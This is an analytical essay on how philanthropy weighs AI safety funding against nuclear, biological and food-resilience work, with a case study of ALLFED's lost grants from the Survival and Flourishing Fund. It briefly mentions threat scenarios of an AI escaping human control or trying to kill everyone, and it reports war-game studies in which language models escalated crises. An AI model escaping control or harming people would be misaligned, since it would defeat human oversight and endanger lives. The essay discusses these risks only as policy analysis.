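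Economists have tried to work out how much to spend on AI safety from the value of the lives at stake. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the figure of about $10 million per life that US agencies use when they set safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. Jones leaves future generations out of the main calculation, so the result doesn't depend on a philosophical view about them.

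Jones assumes that spending x reduces the risk to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year of GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of them and zero in a third, either because the risk was very small or because spending barely reduced it.

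In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, or about 170 times the projected philanthropic total for 2026.

However, the baseline result looks far too high on Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The equations appear to include ten years of benefit from the spending but only one year of its cost. If all ten years of cost are included and the other baseline values stay the same, spending pays for itself only when the initial risk is above about 2.5%.

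This makes the economic case conditional but doesn't refute it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, each of the first dollars spent would return about two dollars, even without counting future generations. To justify the spending, someone who thinks the risk is 1% would have to believe that it is considerably more effective than Jones assumed, or place some value on future generations.

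Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on the low estimates of the computer scientist Yann LeCun. They call the present underinvestment "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the sacrifice would make a good outcome certain, which nobody can guarantee. A donor can only buy a small reduction in the risk, and the calculation doesn't show how large a reduction a given sum would buy.

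Both papers weigh AI safety against ordinary consumption such as cars and holidays. Jones notes that the same method would work for asteroids or climate change. It would also work for nuclear war. AI safety could be badly underfunded compared with holidays while work on preventing nuclear war is even more underfunded. The formula for δ(x) also favours large risks by design, because it gives the first dollar a limited value. In Jones's baseline, a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending, whereas logarithmic returns would justify at least a little spending on every risk.

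### Short timelines

If AI could transform the world within a few years, donors may have to act now or not at all. Coefficient Giving cites this as a main reason for increasing its AI grants so quickly. The head of its AI and biosecurity work points to rapid progress in AI, the rise of systems that write software on their own, and unprecedented revenue growth at the leading companies. Organisations also need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient thinks money they receive today is worth more than money in two years.

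The prospect that AI will soon transform the world also seems to weaken the case for work whose benefits arrive over many years. A programme that trains young diplomats in arms control, and begins to produce results after ten years, may achieve nothing if AI remakes international politics in five. Even a project that works immediately could lose most of its value. A crisis hotline that would have lowered the chance of nuclear war for 30 years would provide only a sixth of that protection if AI made it obsolete after five.

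Uncertainty about the date weakens this argument considerably. Suppose a donor thinks such an AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in thirty. The hotline would then have an expected useful life of 17.5 years, so it would keep 58% of its original value. A donor would need to be very confident that the AI will arrive early before rejecting a project that starts working soon.

Slow AI safety projects may also pay off too late if advanced AI arrives soon. A doctoral scholarship, for example, may not produce an independent researcher for five or six years. Coefficient has set up a team to plan for AI arriving within the next few years, while its other AI teams plan for several possible dates. It believes most of its AI work would still be worth doing if the technology took much longer.

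Short timelines can also leave safety researchers too little time. McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built in 2022. He also guessed that each year of research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those figures, two years would reduce the risk only from 50% to 48%. Urgency makes safety funding more valuable only if the money can produce useful results before the deadline.

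The argument from short timelines also assumes that advanced AI will make protections against other risks irrelevant. That would be true if AI killed everyone or eliminated the other dangers. But if thousands of nuclear warheads remained in service afterwards, the world would still need arms control.

### Whether safe AI would solve the other risks

One argument for AI safety is that safe machines could help to solve other problems, perhaps more effectively. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) makes this argument in reply to sceptics who think other problems should come first, and concludes that nobody has to choose between AI safety and other priorities. But a donor with $1 million does have to choose, and future help from machines is relevant to that choice only if the other problems can wait.

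McAleese explains why the order of events matters by distinguishing state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which come with a particular event. Nuclear war is a state risk, since every year with large arsenals adds to the chance of war. The creation of superintelligent AI is a step risk, because the danger is concentrated around a single transition. If humanity survives that transition with an AI that shares human goals, McAleese expects the AI to be powerful enough to remove the remaining risks.

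A short calculation shows how much this would change. Let b be the chance that humanity avoids every other existential catastrophe until advanced AI arrives, and let a be the chance that the transition to AI then goes well. If safe AI removes all later risks, the chance of surviving in the long run is

b × a

Ord's estimates imply a total risk of about 8% this century from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If that risk is spread evenly and advanced AI arrives in ten years, only about 0.8 percentage points of it fall before the transition. So b is about 0.992, while a is 0.9 on Ord's estimate for AI. Raising a by one percentage point improves the chance of survival by 0.992 points, and raising b by the same amount improves it by 0.9 points.

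Reducing either kind of risk by one percentage point is therefore worth almost the same. The argument favours AI safety because little of the other risk is left to remove once AI helps to reduce it. Without that help, the other dangers would add up to about 8% over the century, close to AI's 10%, but with it they add up to less than a tenth of the risk from AI.

On these estimates, it is fairly safe to assume that no other existential catastrophe will come first, but much less safe to assume this about catastrophes that most people would survive. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and barely affect b. McAleese also points out that war between great powers, or even a breakdown in their relations, could lead to a reckless race to build AI, which would lower a. Preventing a war in the next ten years could therefore help the AI transition go well.

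A safe AI also might not remove the other risks. It might design better vaccines within months, but nuclear disarmament depends on governments that don't trust each other. An AI that obeyed one of them might leave that government's arsenal unchanged or improve it.

Some AI safety work would weaken this argument if it succeeded. Jaan Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for instance, include speed limits on AI development. On McAleese's figures, a one-year delay is worthwhile because it lowers AI risk by about one percentage point and adds only 0.003 points of risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and other state risks. Including Ord's estimates for new technologies such as engineered viruses raises the added risk to about 0.08 points. But if campaigners delayed advanced AI by 30 years, the world would face those years without its help, and four times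 as much of the other risk would come before the transition as in the ten-year case. McAleese therefore recommends working on the other existential risks as well, partly so that humanity can wait if AI safety needs more time.

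## The case that AI makes the other risks worse

Many people who work on weapons policy reject the division, assumed in the arguments so far, between AI risk and the risks of nuclear war and pandemics. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* uses its title phrase for the way AI can amplify biological, nuclear and cyber dangers. If AI does amplify them, money spent on AI safety may also provide some protection from war and disease.

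### AI as a risk multiplier

A risk multiplier makes other catastrophes more likely or worse. AI would directly cause a catastrophe if a system escaped human control and started killing people, but it would be a multiplier if a faulty AI analysis led a president to believe that enemy missiles were on their way. A nuclear war that began this way would also require warheads, a political dispute and a human decision to fire, so people could help prevent it by working on any of those.

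Toby Ord uses a related term, "existential risk factor", for something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could push countries to build and use worse weapons. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argued that AI could play this role without reaching human-level intelligence, for instance if an arms race over AI made governments less willing to cooperate.

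The most thorough policy work on the idea comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* describes an 18-month project, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, on how AI changes nuclear, biological, cyber and military dangers. More than 300 people attended its workshops. The final report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), relies on a formula from national security planning:

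risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people who might do harm and their capabilities, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the damage that follows. AI could raise all three by giving attackers new abilities, making military systems harder to understand and leaving less time to fix mistakes. If risk is the product of the three, raising each by 25% would almost double it.

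A simpler version is enough for comparing budgets. Let p be the yearly chance of some catastrophe in a world without advanced AI, and let m be the factor by which AI changes it. The actual chance is m × p, and AI's share of it is

(m − 1) / m

If AI raises the chance of nuclear war by a quarter (m = 1.25), it accounts for a fifth of the total risk, and if it doubles the chance (m = 2), it accounts for half. The overlap between the budgets therefore depends on m, which is likely to differ between war and disease.

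### Biological attacks

Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill as well as information. AI might reduce the amount of training an attacker needs.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without some of the usual safety filters. The participants spent eight weeks working without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

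The people with AI did slightly better on most individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI could therefore have slightly reduced a beginner's chances or more than doubled them.

The participants might have failed because they did the lab work poorly, which better models would do little to change, or because the models gave them bad advice, which better models would fix. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat logs and laboratory notebooks to find out which. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The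 success rate among people with a workable approach was therefore as high as 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

Rodriguez and colleagues, of the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to how much AI can help a beginner now, though measuring the difference would take a new trial. Jia, Bostock and Mak add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the easiest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard.

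AI makes a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 6.9. The samples were small. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, and 47 with science and programming backgrounds did the long coding tasks, usually one each. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

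Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, reviewed the wider literature and found the same split between digital and physical work. No published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory tests to confirm that it works.

Some of the newest evidence is very weak. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either the company's new model or an existing rival model to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work, and the company said the results were not statistically significant. Because both groups had AI, the trial couldn't show how much AI helps compared with the internet alone.

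There is also some evidence of real attempts to misuse AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on biological misuse of its Claude models. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counted five cases. The users were scientists whose research could have had harmful applications. David Stiefel, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, was encouraged that the company had detected and disrupted every case, and he called the risks manageable. But a company can report only the misuse it detects. The big laboratory trial tested beginners, but Chan and colleagues think people with some training may gain more from AI because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

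Together, the studies make it likely that m is above 1 for deliberate attacks and is rising. They don't quantify m, and they don't apply to natural pandemics, which AI does not make more likely.

### Nuclear crises

Most experiments on AI and nuclear war put a language model in the role of a national leader or close adviser. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders of nuclear-armed powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Occasionally the game replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the model whose action was replaced was told that this was an accident.

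No model ever gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. Press reports said that the models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time, but Payne described strategic nuclear attack as rare.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much milder results from single questions. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the countries and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, and most of these choices were threats. The model most likely to recommend nuclear use did so in 1.9% of its answers, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

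The two studies probably differ largely because of their design, since Payne's models were playing a long contest that one side had to win. For a government that uses AI advisers, the instability of the answers is more worrying. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. An official who consulted such a model twice could easily get different recommendations.

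Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that these states mean it, because no leader would give up the most important decision of their life. It cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. By contrast, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) treats AI in nuclear command systems as the most serious long-term risk from military AI.

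AI could also make leaders more likely to go to war even if it has no role in launching weapons. The AI Frontiers commentary describes three ways this could happen. Governments may think that even a small lag in AI would be fatal, which makes the arms race more frightening than earlier ones. Faked images and faulty analysis may mislead them. New missiles that use AI guidance to steer around defences could cut the time for deciding on a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

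The claim about missiles is plausible, but today's AI companies have little to do with those weapons. Russia declared its Avangard glide weapon operational in 2019, years before the current generation of AI models. An AI safety grant is unlikely to restore the minutes of response time lost to such missiles.

The Federation of American Scientists adds that rivals could corrupt the data that military AI systems depend on, and that even the suspicion of this could be destabilising. Outsiders also have no good way to check a government's promise that humans are in control. But the federation acknowledges that AI has supported decisions in few, if any, real nuclear crises, so there is almost nothing to test these systems against.

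A more useful experiment would compare how experienced officials handle a simulated crisis with and without AI advice. We can learn little about this from tests of models acting alone, and we can't use those tests to estimate m for nuclear war. The case that m is above 1 rests mainly on reasoning about how crises unfold. The reasoning is good, but all the evidence is consistent with both a sceptic's estimate of 1.05 and a pessimist's estimate of 2.

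### AI as protection

AI can also reduce the other risks. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used AI models of proteins during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus would evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI could do a great deal to reduce existential risks, but did not try to estimate the net effect.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue that donors and researchers should speed up protective uses of AI. They suggest forecasting systems that warn of new dangers, automated negotiators that help rival states reach a deal, and tools aimed at particular risks, such as an app that advises people on their own exposure to an infection. Small gains in speed could be valuable if they change the order of events. For example, a detection system is worth far more if it is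 ready a month before AI makes a certain kind of attack easy than if it is ready a month after.

Defence may be harder to speed up than attack. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, point out that protection against disease needs physical equipment that people must manufacture and install, while AI advice can improve much faster. Their point applies less to nuclear crises, where a better translation or a faster check on a suspicious video might help within minutes and costs almost nothing to distribute.

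### Whether AI safety work already covers the other risks

Some people therefore conclude that AI safety and other fields are only partly rivals, because AI safety work already protects people from war and pandemics. Their budgets do overlap. The OpenAI Foundation counts biological defence as part of its work on AI resilience. BlueDot Impact, which Manifund includes among AI safety funders, offers seed grants to people who want to build pandemic defences. AI safety donors also pay for tests of whether models give dangerous biological advice, which are as much biosecurity as AI safety.

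The overlap is limited, however. Even completely successful AI safety work would only bring m back to 1, leaving the original risk p in place. If AI has raised the chance of nuclear war by a quarter, perfect AI safety would remove a fifth of the total risk. The limit is probably higher for biological attacks, because AI could greatly increase the number of people able to attempt one.

The table sorts the work by whether it aims to prevent harm from advanced AI, though individual donors draw the line in different places.

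| Field | What AI safety money can cover | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | AI in warning and command systems; tests of how models advise in a crisis | Arms control, the size of arsenals, ending a war once it has started |
| Biological | Testing and safeguarding AI models; screening of DNA orders | Natural pandemics, laboratory accidents, enforcing the ban on biological weapons |
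| Resilience | Cyber defence; some public health planning | Food supply after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption |

Some of the missing items are small. According to Scharfman and Strahle, the international unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, has four staff and an annual budget of $2.2 million, about what AI safety philanthropy spent every day and a half in 2025. Governments pay for the unit and could easily afford more, so its budget mainly reflects how little they want from it. Still, better safeguards on chatbots would not reveal a secret state weapons programme run by trained scientists.

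Money for work on both AI and nuclear risk may also go to the wrong projects. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that grants and research concentrate on machines launching nuclear weapons, even though arms races, misjudgement and short decision times are more realistic dangers. If this is right, a donor can fund work on "AI and nuclear risk" that does very little to reduce nuclear risk. The commentary lists Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the funders of such research, along with Carnegie and MacArthur, the two foundations best known for nuclear work. So nuclear philanthropy has been paying for some research on AI.

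### Defences that work whatever the cause

The same premise can also support spending more on nuclear, biological and resilience work. If AI makes a catastrophe more likely, anything that protects people from that catastrophe becomes more valuable, even if it has nothing to do with AI. In the formula for marginal value, R × t / S, AI multiplies R by m, so the value of the next dollar spent on the defence becomes m × R × t / S, as long as the defence works as well as before.

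Scharfman and Strahle divide biological defence into delaying an attack, detecting it, withstanding it and combating it. Safeguards on AI models can help delay an attack. A good mask helps people withstand one, and it filters out a virus whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist using an AI assistant. Stockpiled vaccines are less reliable, because an attacker could use AI to design a virus that evades them.

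Crisis hotlines also help with nuclear risks whether or not AI is involved. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report on AI and nuclear weapons from a Washington think tank, recommends a broad set of risk reduction and crisis management mechanisms with China and Russia. A leader who sees a convincing fake video of a rival ordering an attack could use a hotline to check it. The hotline would be just as useful for checking a false alarm from a faulty satellite with no AI in it.

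This conclusion follows from the premise, but it may not change budgets much. If AI raises the risk of nuclear war by a quarter, the value of a hotline also rises by a quarter. That wouldn't settle an argument between fields whose budgets differ by a factor of 20. A much larger increase in risk would matter more. So would a defence that covers many causes of catastrophe, since its value is the sum of its value against each one. But masks and hotlines, like food plans, would be little use against a superintelligent AI trying to kill everyone.

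The Federation of American Scientists supports resilience but warns that it shouldn't excuse risks that governments could have prevented. The summary of its report lists cyber resilience, public health plans and crisis communication, but doesn't mention food.

### The AI angle as a condition of funding

A donor who thinks AI makes other risks worse can also respond by funding only work on the part of each risk that involves AI. SFF has narrowed its priorities towards AI and AI-driven biological risk. Longview, by contrast, keeps separate funds for AI and for nuclear weapons policy.

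There are good reasons for such a condition. A donor who understands AI well can judge an AI proposal better than one about missile treaties. The overlap may also be new enough that good projects are still unfunded. And if other foundations were paying for the rest of nuclear and biological work, an AI donor could sensibly specialise, though this reason is much weaker for nuclear risk now that MacArthur has left the field.

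If AI makes other risks worse, that alone is no reason to drop work on them that doesn't involve AI. Suppose that a country has ten serious nuclear crises in a century and that AI makes each of them twice as dangerous. Diplomacy that prevents one crisis then removes twice as much risk as it would have without AI, even if the diplomats never discuss AI. A donor who believes AI has this effect should value ordinary diplomacy more.

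The argument changes if AI adds a new danger without making the existing ones worse. AI that helps terrorists build a weapon leads to more attacks, but it doesn't make a natural flu pandemic more likely. Work on natural flu is then as valuable as before. It could lose funding to work on engineered viruses, but only because that work has become more valuable.

The Federation of American Scientists is an established nuclear organisation that has received AI money. Its *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* lists six workshop memos from June 2025 to March 2026, on subjects from nuclear command systems to biology. The Future of Life Institute supported the workshops and the final report, and four of the report's five main groups of recommendations concern the testing, control or use of AI systems. The federation still runs its Nuclear Information Project, so there is no sign that the new money displaced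 its older work. But a nuclear expert seeking funding could reasonably conclude that a proposal with AI in the title is more likely to succeed.

### Food after a nuclear war that AI did not cause

Suppose a border clash between India and Pakistan turns into a nuclear war. Soldiers misread each other's movements and a commander panics, with no AI system involved. Smoke from burning cities dims the sun for several years, and harvests fail across much of the world.

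Tests of chatbots, limits on AI in command systems and research on controlling superintelligent machines would not have prevented this war, because none of them deals with its cause, and they would not feed anyone afterwards. AI forecasting tools might help governments decide where to send grain, if someone had built them for that purpose. The main protection would be a plan for growing food with little sunlight and sharing it across borders, which ALLFED has spent years trying to develop.

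An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of conclusion matters. Suppose the yearly chance of such a war is 0.20% without AI and 0.25% with it, and a good food plan would save 10 million lives if the war happened.

| How a donor counts the food plan | Expected lives saved per year |
|---|---|
| Wars that AI did not cause | 20,000 |
| Extra wars due to AI | 5,000 |
| All wars | 25,000 |

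If AI safety work succeeded completely, the plan would still save 20,000 lives a year, so a donor who relies on that work to solve the problem would leave most of it unsolved. A donor who supports defences against any cause counts all 25,000 lives, a quarter more than before AI. A donor who requires a link to AI counts only the extra 5,000, and so undervalues the plan by a factor of five. If AI had made the war five times as likely, that donor would miss only a fifth of the plan's value.

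ALLFED could try to meet the condition by emphasizing the AI-driven cyberattacks on electricity that Denkenberger already cites. But the measures needed after losing electricity, such as running tractors on improvised fuel and moving food by hand, would not provide the new food sources needed in a world without sunlight. A proposal rewritten for an AI donor could easily include a good plan for a power failure but leave out failed harvests.

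## Whether funders moved money and people from other risks to AI

AI safety funding grew while funding for some other fields shrank, but the two trends could be unrelated. Proving displacement requires showing that a funder supported both AI safety and another field, that it changed its priorities at a known date, and that a group it used to support lost money because of the change. The last is the hardest to establish, since funders rarely explain their refusals. A group can also lose a grant because its work got worse, because the funder had less to give, or because different people judged the applications.

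### ALLFED and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The clearest case is ALLFED, which plans how people could eat after a nuclear war. SFF had supplied most of its funding for years. At the end of 2024 ALLFED learned it would get far less than it expected, and Denkenberger attributed this to SFF's shift towards AI safety. In the first half of 2025 he asked the public for $800,000, warning that ALLFED would otherwise have to halve its budget. By November it had cut its programmes and team by half. It was seeking $400,000 beyond what it expected from major funders, to keep its core staff and most important projects going for a year.

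ALLFED has a stake in this explanation, since a charity asking for donations would rather blame a donor's new priorities than the donor's loss of confidence in its work. SFF doesn't publish its reasons for individual grants, but it does publish the amounts, so anyone can check the amounts in ALLFED's account.

ALLFED's grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) varied widely from the start. They rose from $175,000 in the first-half round of 2021 (*SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2021) to $979,000 in the second-half round, when only two groups received more (*SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2021). They fell to $427,000 in the second-half round of 2022 (*SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations*, 2022), then rose to $1,159,000 in the first-half round of 2023 (*SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2023). The table compares seven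 of ALLFED's results with the size of each round, using totals from SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

| SFF round | ALLFED's grant | Total for the round | ALLFED's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | $175,000 | $9.8 million | 1.8% |
| 2021, second half | $979,000 | $9.6 million | 10.2% |
| 2022, second half | $427,000 | $10.0 million | 4.3% |
| 2023, first half | $1,159,000 | $21.0 million | 5.5% |
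| 2023, second half | none | $21.3 million | 0% |
| 2024 | $113,000 | $19.9 million | 0.6% |
| 2025 | $40,000 | $34.9 million | 0.1% |

The 2025 grant was an even weaker endorsement of ALLFED than it looks. SFF pays some applicants an advance, called a speculation grant, before its evaluators finish their work. ALLFED's advance was $40,000, but the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that the evaluators later recommended only $30,000.

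ALLFED's grants vary so much that a single bad year could be chance. The gap in late 2023 may mean only that it didn't apply again so soon after its largest grant. These explanations are less convincing for the next two rounds.

A smaller budget at SFF would explain only part of its 2024 cut to ALLFED's funding. SFF's two rounds in 2023 distributed $42.3 million in total, and its main round in 2024 distributed less than half of that. If ALLFED's funding had shrunk in proportion, it would have received about $545,000 in 2024, nearly five times what it got. SFF's budget may not have shrunk at all. The copy of its homepage in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* shows its total giving rising from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024, though those totals probably count some money in a different year and include grants made outside the main rounds.

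SFF was not short of money in its 2025 round. It had expected to give $10–20 million and ended up recommending $34.33 million. The amount above $20 million was about 18 times what ALLFED was asking the public for. SFF could easily have paid for all of ALLFED's work, but its evaluators preferred other projects.

### How AI can push out a group that nobody thinks less of

SFF's way of choosing grants makes it easy for AI projects to displace work on other risks, because all applicants compete directly with one another. Each evaluator, or "recommender," estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for every applicant. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender. An algorithm then gives each dollar to the applicant for whom it looks most valuable, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

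Suppose a recommender thinks ALLFED's first $500,000 would do 3 units of good per dollar. The money runs out when the best remaining projects offer 2 units per dollar, so ALLFED gets its $500,000. The next year, many new AI groups apply with projects worth 4 units per dollar, and the money runs out when the best remaining projects offer 3.5. ALLFED gets nothing, although the recommender still thinks its first $500,000 would do 3 units of good per dollar.

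Funders probably did move some money and people from other risks to AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who was well placed to know, wrote in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) that donors had less money after the collapse of FTX, while the number of AI safety projects worth funding had increased dramatically. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists him as a recommender on the Main Track, the largest of that year's three panels. That panel gave ALLFED nothing. All of ALLFED's money in 2024 came from another panel and from an average of all the recommenders' views.

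SFF's other decisions also suggest a change of priorities around that time. In 2024 it ran a separate round for hardware that could enforce rules on the use of AI chips, but it had no such round for food or nuclear war. It gave out $4.1 million in the hardware round, slightly more than the maximum it had planned.

### Other explanations for ALLFED's loss

SFF changes its recommenders regularly, so ALLFED may simply have drawn a less sympathetic group. But the recommenders' interest in AI can't be the whole explanation, because ALLFED received its largest grant in the early 2023 round, when the three recommenders who made their names public were Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro and Daniel Kokotajlo, all known for their work on AI risk. Even if the recommenders do explain the change, the people who run a fund choose its recommenders, and that choice partly reflects their own priorities.

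ALLFED had also lost a backer for reasons unrelated to AI. Tieman, Cassidy and colleagues disclosed in *2022 ALLFED highlights* (2022) that the FTX Future Fund had given ALLFED a grant. FTX's bankruptcy could explain why ALLFED was so vulnerable when SFF cut its support, but not why SFF cut it. SFF's large grant a few months after the bankruptcy may have been partly meant to replace the lost FTX money. If so, 2023 was an unusually good year, and comparing later years with it exaggerates the fall in funding.

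ALLFED's account includes one cause other than AI. It wrote in November 2025 that some funders were preoccupied with the gap in global health left by USAID, the American foreign aid agency. Government aid cuts can therefore reduce the private money available for work on catastrophic risks.

None of these explanations accounts for SFF cutting ALLFED's grant by about two-thirds in 2025 while distributing 76% more money overall. The shift to AI probably caused most of the loss, though SFF has not said that it would have kept funding ALLFED if AI had been less urgent.

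ALLFED received at least $2.74 million from SFF in 2021–2023, or about $900,000 a year. Compared with that average, it lost roughly $870,000 a year, close to the $800,000 it tried to raise from the public. The loss is about 3% of what SFF gave to AI in 2025 and less than 0.2% of all AI safety philanthropy that year. ALLFED could therefore lose half its team over an amount that could make almost no difference to AI safety.

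### Which other causes lost money at SFF

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that about 86% of the 2025 round went to AI and about 7% to biosecurity. Its author, Juan Garcia, also co-wrote ALLFED's 2022 highlights, so he had a stake in the result. But his lowest estimate for biosecurity, $2.254 million, exactly matches SFF's listed recommendations for SecureBio and SecureDNA, two groups that clearly work on biosecurity.

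AI's share was lower in earlier rounds. By a rough count of the grantees, groups working mainly on AI received about 40% of the money in the second half of 2021, 65% in the first half of 2023 and at least 70% in 2024. The 2021 figure is probably too low, because SFF gave another 15% of that round to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many AI grants.

A falling share of SFF's grants can still mean more money, since SFF was giving away much more by 2025. The next table therefore gives dollar amounts for biosecurity, for ALLFED and for three groups that work on catastrophic risks in general: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Global Shield, which promotes government policy on such risks. The late 2023 figures come from the list published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023).

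| Recipients of SFF money | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity groups | none obvious | $1.5 million | $0.6 million | $2.6 million |
| ALLFED | $1.15 million | $1.16 million | $0.11 million | $0.04 million |
| Three general groups | $0.23 million | $0.08 million | $0.48 million | none |

Biosecurity's funding and its share of the total both grew over the whole period, despite a poor year in 2024. The general groups did well that year, mainly because Global Shield received $424,000, while ALLFED's funding collapsed. SFF was therefore still willing to fund some work outside AI and biology, but a year later all three had disappeared from its list.

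Nuclear policy groups lost almost no grant money because they had received almost none. No obvious nuclear weapons organisation appears in the grant lists from these years. The money SFF withdrew had supported work on surviving a nuclear war, mostly through ALLFED.

These lists probably understate the change, because some grantees changed what they work on. Garcia noticed that many organisations SFF had funded before had moved mainly into AI in the previous year or two. A general research group that does this can keep its grant while the funder's support for its old subject disappears.

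The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) may be broadening the range of causes it funds again. For 2026 it planned to distribute $20–40 million, including a new round of $2–4 million for climate change and other rounds for animal welfare and human enhancement. It set nothing aside for nuclear war or food, so ALLFED would still have to compete with the AI groups in the main round.

### Whether the largest funder did the same

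ALLFED has argued that most funders of catastrophic risk work have moved the vast majority of their efforts to AI and AI-driven biological risk since 2024. The grant lists support this claim for SFF, but for Open Philanthropy, which is many times larger, the evidence is against it. Open Philanthropy also had no ALLFED funding to redirect, because it had never given ALLFED a grant.

A public spreadsheet tracks effective altruist grants, and in 2025 its compiler concluded that total giving had fallen steadily since FTX collapsed and that money for global health was shrinking to make room for AI and other long-term risks. Readers then pointed out missing data, including perhaps half of Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks that year. The compiler added more sources and withdrew some of these conclusions, because total giving no longer appeared to be falling and GiveWell, which recommends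 global health charities, seemed to be holding its funding steady. The new figures are hard to compare with earlier years because the extra data covers mostly 2024 and 2025.

The compiler also quickly broke down Open Philanthropy's grants for long-term risks. AI funding had grown, while funding for the other areas was about the same as over the previous five years or so. If that is right, AI's extra money was either new or came from causes such as global health, so it did not displace funding for other catastrophic risks.

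One reader couldn't reconcile this with the state of the field, since ALLFED had downsized and both the Cambridge centre and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had shrunk. The compiler replied that the breakdown left out SFF. Funding for risks other than AI could therefore have held steady at Open Philanthropy while SFF dropped ALLFED. Coefficient's biosecurity commitments have since risen sharply.

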